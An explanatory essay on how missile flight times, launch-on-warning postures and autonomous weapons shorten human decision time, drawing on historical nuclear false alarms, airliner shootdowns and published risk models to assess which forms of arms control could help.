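# Arms control and weapons that leave little time for human decision

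## What makes a human decision cycle short, and what can arms control limit?

Arms control is any agreed or reciprocated restraint on the development, number, deployment or use of weapons. It may take the form of a treaty, a custom or an unspoken understanding. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that even unspoken understandings have sometimes worked.

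States have usually turned to arms control because a weapon was cruel, expensive or spreading. Some weapons raise a different concern because they leave people very little time to think. The United States and Russia keep nuclear missiles ready to fire within minutes, partly so that a president can launch them before an incoming attack destroys them. Warships carry guns that shoot at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim, and armed forces have been developing weapons that pick their own targets after someone switches them on. Whether arms control can reduce the dangers depends a good deal on what makes the decision time so short.

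Any use of a weapon involves a decision cycle of detecting something, assessing it, deciding how to respond, and acting. Decision time is the time left for a person to judge and choose after accounting for detection, assessment and the sending of orders. It can shrink for three reasons: the attacking weapon has a short flight time, a state's posture (how it places and readies its forces) requires it to launch before impact, or people have delegated the choice to a machine. A treaty that addresses one of these causes may leave the others unchanged.

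### Thirty minutes, less overheads

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, needs about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who spent decades arguing against keeping missiles on alert, worked out what happens to those minutes if the president wants to fire back before the Russian warheads land. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, gave this schedule:

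| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Satellites pick up the missiles' hot exhaust; warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
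| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president picks an option and proves his or her identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the order; launch crews check it and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | The ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Of the 27 minutes before the first explosion, finding out about the attack and telling the president takes ten, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes another ten. That leaves seven minutes for the president to decide. Ground radars, which provide a second, independent check, detect the incoming missiles somewhere between minute 10 and minute 15, so the president may have only satellite evidence for most of those seven minutes.

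Other calculations of the time left for the president to decide give different results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) puts it at 12 minutes at most, "and likely much less". Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* puts it at two or three minutes at best. Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) gives six minutes or less for some high-threat situations, after a briefing that may last only 30 seconds. The estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how long the warning crews need and how late an order can go out. Elsewhere, Lewis allows only two minutes for the ICBM launch process itself, while Blair allows ten between the president's choice and the last missile leaving its silo.

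Blair and the Union of Concerned Scientists both wanted the missiles taken off alert, so readers might doubt their arithmetic, but a study that defends the ability to launch quickly gives the same order of magnitude. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), which Congress required, also allows the president only "a limited number of minutes" in the worst case.

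They object to showing the schedule as a straight line from warning to launch, because that makes the launch look like the natural end of the process, when a president can always decline and wait. In their account, the president and advisers move back and forth between working out what is happening and working out what to do. That is a fair correction to any chart like the one above, but it helps least where time is shortest, and they themselves note that there is more of this back-and-forth when the pressure is lower.

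The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes an emergency conference between the president and the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, but only the president has the authority to order a launch. Blair reported that in exercises and real incidents, key advisers often failed to join the call in time, and sometimes none of them did.

### The same sum from close range

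A submarine can carry its missiles much nearer to the target before firing. Blair gave a flight time of 15 minutes for missiles from forward-deployed submarines. On his 2019 schedule, everything other than the president's deliberation takes 20 minutes, so even if the president decided instantly, the warheads would arrive before the missiles in the silos could be launched.

Faster assumptions leave a little time for the decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists allowed up to three minutes for detection, three or four for assessment and one for the briefing. Blair's 2018 article estimated that the silo missiles would launch within five minutes of the order. Together these steps take 12 or 13 minutes, which leaves the president two or three, on the optimistic assumption that nobody hesitates and no communication line fails. According to a U.S. Senate document from around 1980, submarine missiles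 could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts before the slower ICBMs arrive. The president might then have to finish the assessment with whatever equipment survived.

Flight times can in principle fall further. Ballistic missiles normally climb far above the atmosphere, but on a depressed trajectory they take a flatter, quicker path. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and ex-Soviet submarine missiles could attack bomber bases this way from about 2,000 kilometres, and possibly from 3,000, with flight times comparable to the time an ICBM needs to launch or a bomber needs to escape. Hitting hardened targets such as silos would have needed a new manoeuvring warhead. The shortest flight times in this literature describe what the hardware could do and should not be read as plans. In the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories*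 (1982), analysts expected Soviet submarines to use standard trajectories, with longer flights than the theoretical minimum.

Newer missiles have revived the worry. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, contrasted the half hour that ICBMs allow with flights of as little as five minutes for some hypersonic missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. These flights are brief partly because the missiles are fast, but mostly because they are launched close to their targets. Over intercontinental distances, hypersonic gliders are slower than comparable ballistic missiles on depressed trajectories, according to Tracy and Wright in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*. Ballistic missiles can also arrive within minutes when launched from nearby. One fired from Kaliningrad, the Russian enclave on the Baltic, would reach London in about six minutes, according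 to The Independent.

### Why silos create a deadline and submarines relieve it

Missile flight time sets the length of the warning, but a country's nuclear posture determines whether its leader must decide to launch within that time. With six minutes of warning, compared with an American president's thirty, a British prime minister would have almost no chance to take shelter or ask a question. But Britain keeps its nuclear missiles on submarines, and a submarine at sea would survive the destruction of London, so the prime minister would not need to order retaliation within those six minutes.

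The deadline comes from launch on warning, which means launching nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Chambers and colleagues say a government faces this choice when it has warning that some of its forces are under threat, cannot move them to safety, and can still fire them in time. Bombers don't meet the second condition because, given enough notice, their crews can fly them elsewhere. Submarines on patrol don't meet it either, because they are hard to find and can take evasive action. ICBMs in silos meet all three conditions. Their positions are fixed, and the American command system can launch them within minutes.

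The arrangement grew out of an earlier one for bombers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the United States began keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock in 1961 so that a surprise attack could not catch them on the runway. It stopped in 1968, after several accidents, and relied instead on crews who could take off on warning. Missiles had been on alert since 1962. A commander can launch a bomber on a doubtful warning and recall it an hour later, but a missile cannot be recalled and has no self-destruct mechanism, so an alert posture that was reasonably safe with aircraft was more dangerous with missiles. The Soviet Union lacked a warning system that could support the same posture until the early 1970s. The US Defense Department has more recently reported that China is moving towards it.

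A second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate, removes a president's reason to hurry. The American submarine fleet can "patiently wait for months for direction from higher authority", as Blair put it. If enough weapons will survive, a president who doubts a warning can wait to see whether a weapon explodes. Such a force also discourages attack, because striking first would not prevent retaliation. Strategists use the term crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first, even if it fears war. Time is part of the idea in a 1985 definition from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which Altmann and Sauer (2017) quote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Under that definition, a weapon is destabilising if it adds incentives "to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information".

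Chambers and colleagues think American silos create little pressure to launch quickly. Successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack, the official American term for firing the ICBMs before incoming warheads can destroy them. If an enemy targeted a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain, along with the bombers and submarines. Only a massive and apparently successful strike would press the president to fire, and they consider that extremely unlikely. They recommend keeping the option because a Russian planner who cannot be sure of catching the ICBMs on the ground has one more reason not to attack.

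Critics answer that the working procedures differ from the declared policy. General Lee Butler, who commanded US strategic forces in the early 1990s, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair (2007) called it going to war by checklist. An earlier critique from within the Carter administration, which the National Security Archive (2019) published, accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

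Butler's testimony deserves weight because he ran part of the system, but it describes the 1990s, and outsiders cannot inspect the exercises that Blair cited as evidence of continuing pressure. The two camps still agree that pressure to launch rises with the share of the force that an attack would destroy, and both worry about command. Submarines would survive an attack, but nobody could give them orders if the president, the successors and the communication links did not. A government that fears losing its ability to give orders therefore has a reason to hurry even if all its missiles are safe.

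### When a machine makes the choice

A gun that defends a warship has far less time to act. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers five kilometres in roughly 15 seconds. In that time, the ship's defences have to detect the missile, predict its path, aim and hit it, which leaves no time for people to confer.

Armed forces have long handled this by automating the whole sequence. Altmann and Sauer describe defensive weapons, fixed in place or mounted on ships and trailers, that can identify, track and engage incoming missiles or mortar shells on their own. Crews can set them up so that no person takes part in the engagement. People then make their decision earlier, when they choose whether to switch on the automatic mode given what else is flying nearby. The commander of a land-based air-defence battery can face the same choice. If the chosen setting preserves a veto, an operator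 can still stop a shot, but must do so within the same few seconds and relies largely on data from the machine's own sensors.

The person who flips that switch at least knows roughly what will happen next. These weapons repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits, in fairly controlled surroundings, against objects with nobody inside. Altmann and Sauer therefore class them as automatic, though they admit that the line is blurry. Some defensive systems can fire back at the place a shell came from, where there may well be people.

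An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's 2012 directive used nearly the same words. A ship's gun in automatic mode might also qualify under this definition, but the important difference is what the operator knows when switching the weapon on. Altmann and Sauer have in mind weapons that operate for long periods in open and changing surroundings and attack crewed vehicles, buildings or individual people. An operator might release one in the morning, and that afternoon it might attack a truck that was nowhere near the area at the time of release.

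This changes the order of the decision cycle. In the nuclear case, sensors detect, officers assess, a president decides and crews act. With an autonomous weapon, the person decides first, and the machine then detects, assesses and acts. The operator may have had all week to think, but has no time to decide at the moment of attack, and extra hours beforehand would not reveal what the target will turn out to be. Measures that slow decisions, the natural remedy for missiles on alert, therefore do little here. More useful limits would cover where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what, or would require that someone can still stop it. These are all forms of human control, meaning people's ability to judge, limit and stop a use of force. States dispute how much human control a weapon needs.

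Speed is the main reason to delegate decisions to machines. Signals take time to travel between a remotely piloted aircraft and its operator, so an opponent whose aircraft acts without an operator gains an advantage. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only "in things that go faster than human reaction time". He conceded that a less scrupulous competitor might force the United States to reconsider.

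Short flight times create pressure to automate even decisions about nuclear weapons. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American commentators whom Klare quotes, argued that faster attacks may require an AI-based system with predetermined responses that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". Jack Shanahan, the general who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, replied that the United States did not need such a system. Klare himself is concerned about a less dramatic use of software, to sort the warnings and narrow the list of responses before a president sees it. The president would still make the final decision in the same few minutes, but the software would already have shaped the options.

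### Five kinds of arms control

Non-proliferation is arms control that aims to stop more states or groups from getting a weapon. The standard example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Keeping nuclear weapons from new states can limit the number of leaders who ever have to decide under this time pressure, and the number of hostile neighbours who could hit each other's capitals within a few minutes. It can therefore prevent some short flight times in the future, but it does not slow missiles that already exist, take them off alert or put a person back in charge of them.

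Prohibition goes further and bars a weapon outright for those who join. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines bears on delegation, because a soldier who buries a mine leaves the choice of victim to a crude device that goes off when someone steps on it. Prohibitions can also address short flight times. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, now defunct, eliminated a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, some of which could reach their targets in Europe far sooner than an ICBM could cross the Arctic. Gronlund and Wright proposed banning faster boosters and manoeuvring warheads for submarine missiles, and setting a minimum peak altitude for test flights. The test limit could help because a navy is unlikely to rely on an untested trajectory for a surprise attack.

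Numerical limits let states keep a weapon but cap how many they have. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 capped the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. Caps on such defences, or on missiles with several warheads, make it safer to wait before launching because they reduce the fear of a first strike. Altmann and Sauer recall that missiles with several warheads each increased that fear, and so the pressure to launch on warning, and they also consider missile defence destabilising. One missile with several warheads can threaten several silos, which makes striking first look advantageous, and a defence might then intercept the few missiles that survive the strike.

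Measures to lengthen decision time can also work against each other. Because submarine missiles can arrive so quickly, Gronlund and Wright suggested that deep cuts in their number, or even their elimination, might be desirable. But submarines can survive an attack, so they also let a president wait until after it lands to decide how to respond. A treaty that lengthened flight times by scrapping submarines could leave both sides more dependent on missiles in silos.

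Rules on deployment or use let states keep the weapons but restrict where they put them, how ready they keep them, or what they do with them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, restricts deployment by forbidding states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. This kind of arms control has the widest reach of the five. A rule that keeps launchers away from a border lengthens flight time. De-alerting, meaning reversible changes that lengthen the time needed to launch nuclear weapons, changes posture. A rule that an operator must be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon limits delegation. However, states can often undo such measures quickly, and some are hard to obey in combat. CNAS cites the early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and on bombing from the air as cases where states showed restraint at first but abandoned it once the practical difficulties became plain.

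Confidence-building measures are exchanges of information, notice or contact that lower the risk of misreading without limiting weapons. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Notice of a test can speed up assessment, because an officer who expects a launch from a particular place on a particular day can explain it sooner and may not need to alert the president. It does not change flight time, posture or delegation.

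## Does less time to decide make mistaken attacks more likely?

People who receive warning of an attack spend much of their time checking whether the warning is true. If they need all of that time, cutting it should lead to more mistakes. The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 give some evidence of how the checking works and how long it takes.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

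On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed what looked like a Soviet strike of 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the data ran for three minutes, and that NORAD needed eight minutes from when it first appeared to become confident that there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six minutes to learn that satellite data did not confirm an attack. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

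Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, because software for testing NORAD's computers had fed the live display. Nobody worked out exactly how this happened. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

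Investigators did find the cause of the next alarms. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the events of 3 June 1980 in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

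Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided the data was false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different data.

A failing 46-cent chip caused the false alerts. NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of those zeros to twos at random, and NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending. Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, each alert lasted three minutes.

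One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits the 1980 fault, a chip that turned zeros into twos, but 250 does not, and Gates blamed exercise tapes, which caused the 1979 alarm.

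A real launch could take as long to assess as a false alarm. In March 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the emergency conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka.

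Three, five and eight minutes are all within the ten that Blair's schedule allows for detecting an ICBM attack and briefing the president. An attack by a nearby submarine would leave much less time to spare, since eight minutes of doubt would use up more than half of a 15-minute flight.

### The Soviet and Russian alarms of 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The reports were caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, looked for visual confirmation, found none and reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, he later explained that a real attack would have come as a barrage and that he did not trust the satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, also showed nothing.

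*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a procedure that makes the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war less certain. On receiving an alarm, Soviet leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and there would have been no explosions to detect on the night of Petrov's false alarm.

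The Soviet Union considered launch on warning but rejected it as its main option. It had no forward radars to detect missiles early, and it expected to be able to retaliate after losing most of its force. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig warns that the record consists mostly of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, though Podvig suspects the underlying procedure has changed little.

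The 1995 alarm went higher up the chain of command. On 25 January, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Radar officers at Olenegorsk, in north-western Russia, saw what seemed to be a four-stage missile whose altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident II. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) says the crew did not know about the scientific launch. Because advance notice had not reached them, it could not shorten their assessment.

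The alert activated President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase". A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) cites several sources who say officials in Moscow quickly saw the mistake and stood down.

### Accidents and the decisions that follow them

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war" but may trigger the decisions that do. He concluded that the remedy must include constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents.

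When neither side gains by striking first, a government can respond to a doubtful alarm by looking for better evidence. If striking first brings a large advantage, the same alarm puts the government under strong pressure to attack. It also knows that the enemy is under similar pressure and so more likely to attack, which gives it another reason to hurry.

Schelling therefore distinguished forces that are prone to accidents from forces that are prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents than keeping them on runways, but it lets both sides respond more calmly to an ambiguous warning.

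Arms control that reduces the number of weapons may mean fewer accidents, but it can also make a country quicker to fire if its remaining force is small and vulnerable. Schelling preferred agreements that would help each side reassure the other in an emergency, for instance by confirming that an explosion was an accident. He also wanted the two sides to plan how they would stand down together, since whichever relaxed first would be exposed to attack.

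The 1980 alarms fit his argument well. Starting a bomber's engines protects it from attack without committing anyone to further action, so SAC could react within seconds while other people checked whether the alarms were real. Autonomous weapons fit the argument less well because the person makes the decision before the alarm.

### Shootdowns

Air-defence crews have made the mistake that the nuclear commanders avoided. Three cases stand out.

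| Incident | What the crew thought it saw | Time to decide | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, Persian Gulf, 1988 | An Iranian fighter attacking the ship | Under four minutes | 290 |
| British Tornado, Iraq war, 2003 | A missile homing on the battery's radar | About one minute | 2 |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, Tehran, 2020 | A cruise missile | About ten seconds | 176 |

The US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air 655. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation attributed the misreading to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

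The Tornado was returning to base when an American Patriot battery fired on it. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile. British investigators criticised the broad criteria behind that classification, the Patriot crew's training and the battery's lack of communications. They also thought the Tornado's identification system had probably failed. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

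The Iranian unit that shot down flight 752 was expecting American retaliation for missiles Iran had fired at US forces in Iraq hours earlier. Iran's official investigation said the crew had failed to realign the launcher's radar after moving it, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator fired without the required approval. An Iranian general said the operator had been unable to reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

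Time alone does not explain why these cases ended in mistaken attacks and the nuclear alarms did not. The captain of the *Vincennes* had slightly longer than the three minutes that each June 1980 alert lasted. The officers in 1980 had several command posts comparing data, were not in the middle of a battle, and could reverse their first response. The shootdown crews believed they might die if they waited, and they could not recall their missiles after firing.

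The comparison is also biased because investigators study the airliners that crews shot down, and nobody keeps a list of those that crews correctly left alone under the same pressure. The three cases can therefore show how haste contributes to a mistake, but not how often it does.

The Patriot shootdowns are a standard example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and look less hard for evidence against it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. A person with a minute to decide can reject the machine's answer but has little time to find a reason to do so.

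The crew that shot down Iran Air 655 misread correct data from the Aegis system, so mistrusting the machine would not have saved the plane. In 1983, Petrov's mistrust of his satellites helped him judge correctly that an alarm was false. More reliable satellites would have given him fewer false alarms, but also less reason to doubt that one.

### When the other side reacts too

One side's false alarm could also lead the other side into a mistake. After the American false alarms of June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert, starting a "chain reaction". An unnamed defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

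A flash war would be a much faster version of this, in which opposing automated systems react to each other and escalate without anyone intending it. Suppose one side's drones treat a radar lock as hostile and jam the radar, and the other side's air defences treat jamming as the start of an attack and fire. Both systems follow their instructions correctly, but together they escalate by mistake. Neither side could test for this in advance because neither knows the other's instructions.

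The name recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and most of the way back up within about half an hour. An automatic five-second halt in one important futures market helped end the fall. In 1980 a telephone call from SAC to NORAD served the same purpose. Two weapons that exchange fire within a second leave no time for such a call unless someone has built in a pause.

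### A simple model of the risk

Suppose that serious false alarms arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per year, and that each has the same chance, *p*, that nobody recognises it in time to prevent a launch. Mistaken launches then arrive at a rate of *a* × *p* per year. The chance of at least one in *T* years is:

**1 − exp(−*a p T*)**

With one serious alarm every ten years (*a* = 0.1), a *p* of 2% gives a 9.5% chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years. Reducing *p* to 0.5% lowers that chance to 2.5%. The alarm rate is roughly what the four episodes above imply for the two countries together, but the values of *p* are illustrative.

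Decision time affects *p*. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm is exponentially distributed with an average of *y* minutes, so the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is exp(−*w*/*y*). If the average is two minutes, 2% of alarms would still be unresolved after 7.8 minutes and 0.5% after 10.6. If every unresolved alarm led to a launch, the extra 2.8 minutes would cut the rate of mistaken launches to a quarter.

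That is the clearest argument that short decision times are dangerous, but it depends on how the times needed to resolve alarms are distributed. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an exponential distribution mostly on theoretical grounds. If a few alarms take an hour to resolve, three more minutes would make little difference in those cases. An unresolved alarm also need not lead to a launch, since a leader can choose to wait out the apparent attack.

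The simple formula also treats alarms as independent and equally dangerous. The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 were not independent, because the same chip caused both. An alarm during a crisis would probably be harder to dismiss than the same alarm at a calmer time.

### What the published estimates say

Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model of this kind for the United States and Russia. It follows an alarm through the stages of American procedure, from a first conference of duty officers to one that includes the president, and assumes that Russia's procedure is similar. In a June 2013 preprint, they estimated the annual probability of a mistaken launch at 2% on average, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%.

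If the annual probability stayed constant for 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in that time would be 1% at the bottom of that range, about 36% at the median and 97% at the top.

Part of the reason is a lack of data. The false-alarm rates come from 1977 to 1983, and NORAD has released none since the mid-1980s. The larger problem is that no leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so the study had no launches on which to base its estimate. It started by treating every launch probability from zero to one as equally likely, then updated on the cases in which no leader launched. The study identified only one false alarm, the 1995 rocket, that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. With one case and no launch, this method gives an average launch probability of one in three. Someone who first assumed that leaders are very reluctant to launch would get a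 far lower figure from the same evidence.

The paper acknowledges that some of its inputs are probably too high, but also notes that the model leaves out other ways for a war to start. In a version where leaders never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, the median risk fell to 0.3% a year. In the main version, crises account for about half of the risk, although the model's inputs put the two countries in crisis for well under 1% of the time.

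For comparison, they cite Martin Hellman's earlier estimate that deterrence has an annual failure rate of about 1%. Their median agrees with his figure, but this is weaker support than it looks, because Hellman was counting all causes of nuclear war and they borrowed his estimate of how often crises occur.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. Its median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and to 0.5% if only one did. Decision time was also among the inputs that contributed most to the uncertainty in the results. But the model is built on the assumption that more time helps people resolve alarms, so it can estimate the size of that benefit but cannot confirm that it exists.

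### Robustness or luck?

Official observers have drawn very different conclusions from the same events. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States anywhere near nuclear war. In their view the system had worked, because people correctly judged the faulty data and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". By then the government had spent more than $16 million on repairs, and GAO found that false events were still occurring.

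Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, also expected more false alarms but trusted "human safeguards" to contain them. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, thought this too optimistic. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation, officers might have been jumpier and launched bombers, or worse.

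The four alarms are too few to show that people reliably catch false alarms. Even if each had had a 50% chance of leading to a launch, there would have been a 6% chance that none of them did. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance per alarm is below 2% would take about 150 serious alarms, all caught. NORAD held 147 conferences on possibly threatening detections between January 1979 and June 1980, but only four became threat assessment conferences, the next level of alarm. Most of the others are probably poor evidence of how people would handle a convincing alarm.

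In both 1979 and 1980, people caught the error by comparing the processed warning with the sensors' own data, so their success was more than a lucky guess. This is good evidence that the American system could catch data-processing faults in peacetime, given several minutes. In 1983 the sensor itself was wrong, and Petrov had to rely partly on his idea of what an American attack would look like. None of the four alarms came at the height of a crisis like the one in 1962, and none tested people who had only two or three minutes.

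A false alarm can cause problems even after officers recognise it as false. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after officers had dismissed the June data, and wondered whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals.

### Can faster machines give people more time?

Faster warning equipment can give a government more time to decide. In the early 1960s, American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Satellites later raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes by detecting missiles earlier.

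The equipment also brought new kinds of error. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in the computers and communications that handled the sensor data, while the sensors worked properly. Afterwards NORAD changed its test message so it no longer looked like an attack warning. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should check NORAD's warning against the raw sensor data before alerting the bomber crews. Software that made this comparison in a second would leave more time for judgement if it used separate sensors and showed the officer where they disagreed.

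A government can also gain time by demanding less evidence of an attack, but the warnings its leader considers are then more likely to be false. Barrett and colleagues compare a strict standard, which requires both satellites and radar to report an attack, with a looser one, which requires only one of them. Their best guess is that a Russian leader facing an apparent ICBM attack would have 11 minutes to decide under the strict standard and 16 under the looser one. They assume that both countries would switch to the looser standard in a crisis.

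## Are civilians held hostage by weapons that must be used quickly?

If someone had launched nuclear weapons in response to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, most of the dead would have been civilians in American and Soviet cities. Fred Iklé had already argued in the January 1973 issue of *Foreign Affairs* that such people were hostages. He was criticizing nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening devastating retaliation. According to Nacht's *Nuclear Deterrence to the End of the Century* (1983), Iklé was then head of the social science department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He later ran the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and became an under secretary of defense.

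### Iklé's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A nuclear deterrent threatens the other country's population, and most of those people have done no wrong.
2. If the threat fails once, they may die in their millions, so it has to work without fail for as long as both sides rely on it.
3. Nobody can exclude a fatal accident, an unauthorised launch or a leader whom the threat does not frighten.
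4. Governments insist on retaliating promptly, which removes the time in which someone might notice a mistake and correct it.
5. Civilians on both sides therefore stand to die for mistakes that they cannot influence.

In Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011), the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon collected the main passages of Iklé's essay. Iklé complained that the jargon of strategic analysis "works like a narcotic". Planners spoke of "assured destruction" without saying what they would destroy, and he thought "assured genocide" would have been more truthful. He cited Winston Churchill's 1955 admission that deterrence did not cover "lunatics or dictators in the mood of Hitler", and accused later strategists of ignoring this gap. He also addressed speed, writing that "time is the best healer of mistakes, whether technical or human".

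The longer people have to live under the threat, the more reliable it must be. For a 99% chance of getting through a century without a failure, the chance of failure has to stay below about one in 10,000 a year. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for a mistaken launch, 0.9% a year, would give only a 40% chance. That estimate is shaky, but it would have to be 90 times too high for the actual risk to meet the standard.

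The lack of a nuclear war since 1945 does not prove that deterrence worked either. Arms Control Wonk's *Fred Iklé on the Second Nuclear Age* reprints a post-Cold War passage in which Iklé calls non-use a fact but the success of deterrence "an interpretation of recent history". Perhaps the threats worked. Perhaps neither side much wanted to attack, or both were lucky.

Some philosophers have questioned whether the threatened civilians are innocent. Gregory Kavka suggested that Soviet civilians were partly responsible for their government's conduct and so partly liable to a threatened attack. Shue (1985), in *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence*, rejected this outright, because most of them had no voice in a dictatorship's policies and many were children. Shue's argument is stronger. Kavka's reasoning would also make American voters more liable than Soviet factory workers, since the voters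 had chosen their leaders, and it would not justify threatening young children in either country.

The theologian Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Drivers would slow down, but the arrangement would still be monstrous. The political philosopher Michael Walzer answered that the baby is already suffering, whereas people under a nuclear threat work and raise families much as usual. Their position is therefore less cruel than an ordinary hostage's, although that doesn't change what would happen to them if the threat failed.

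### The threat and the hurry are separate problems

Iklé objected on moral grounds to governments threatening innocent people with death to influence their leaders. He also objected on practical grounds to forces that must fire within minutes, because they leave nobody time to find out that a warning was false.

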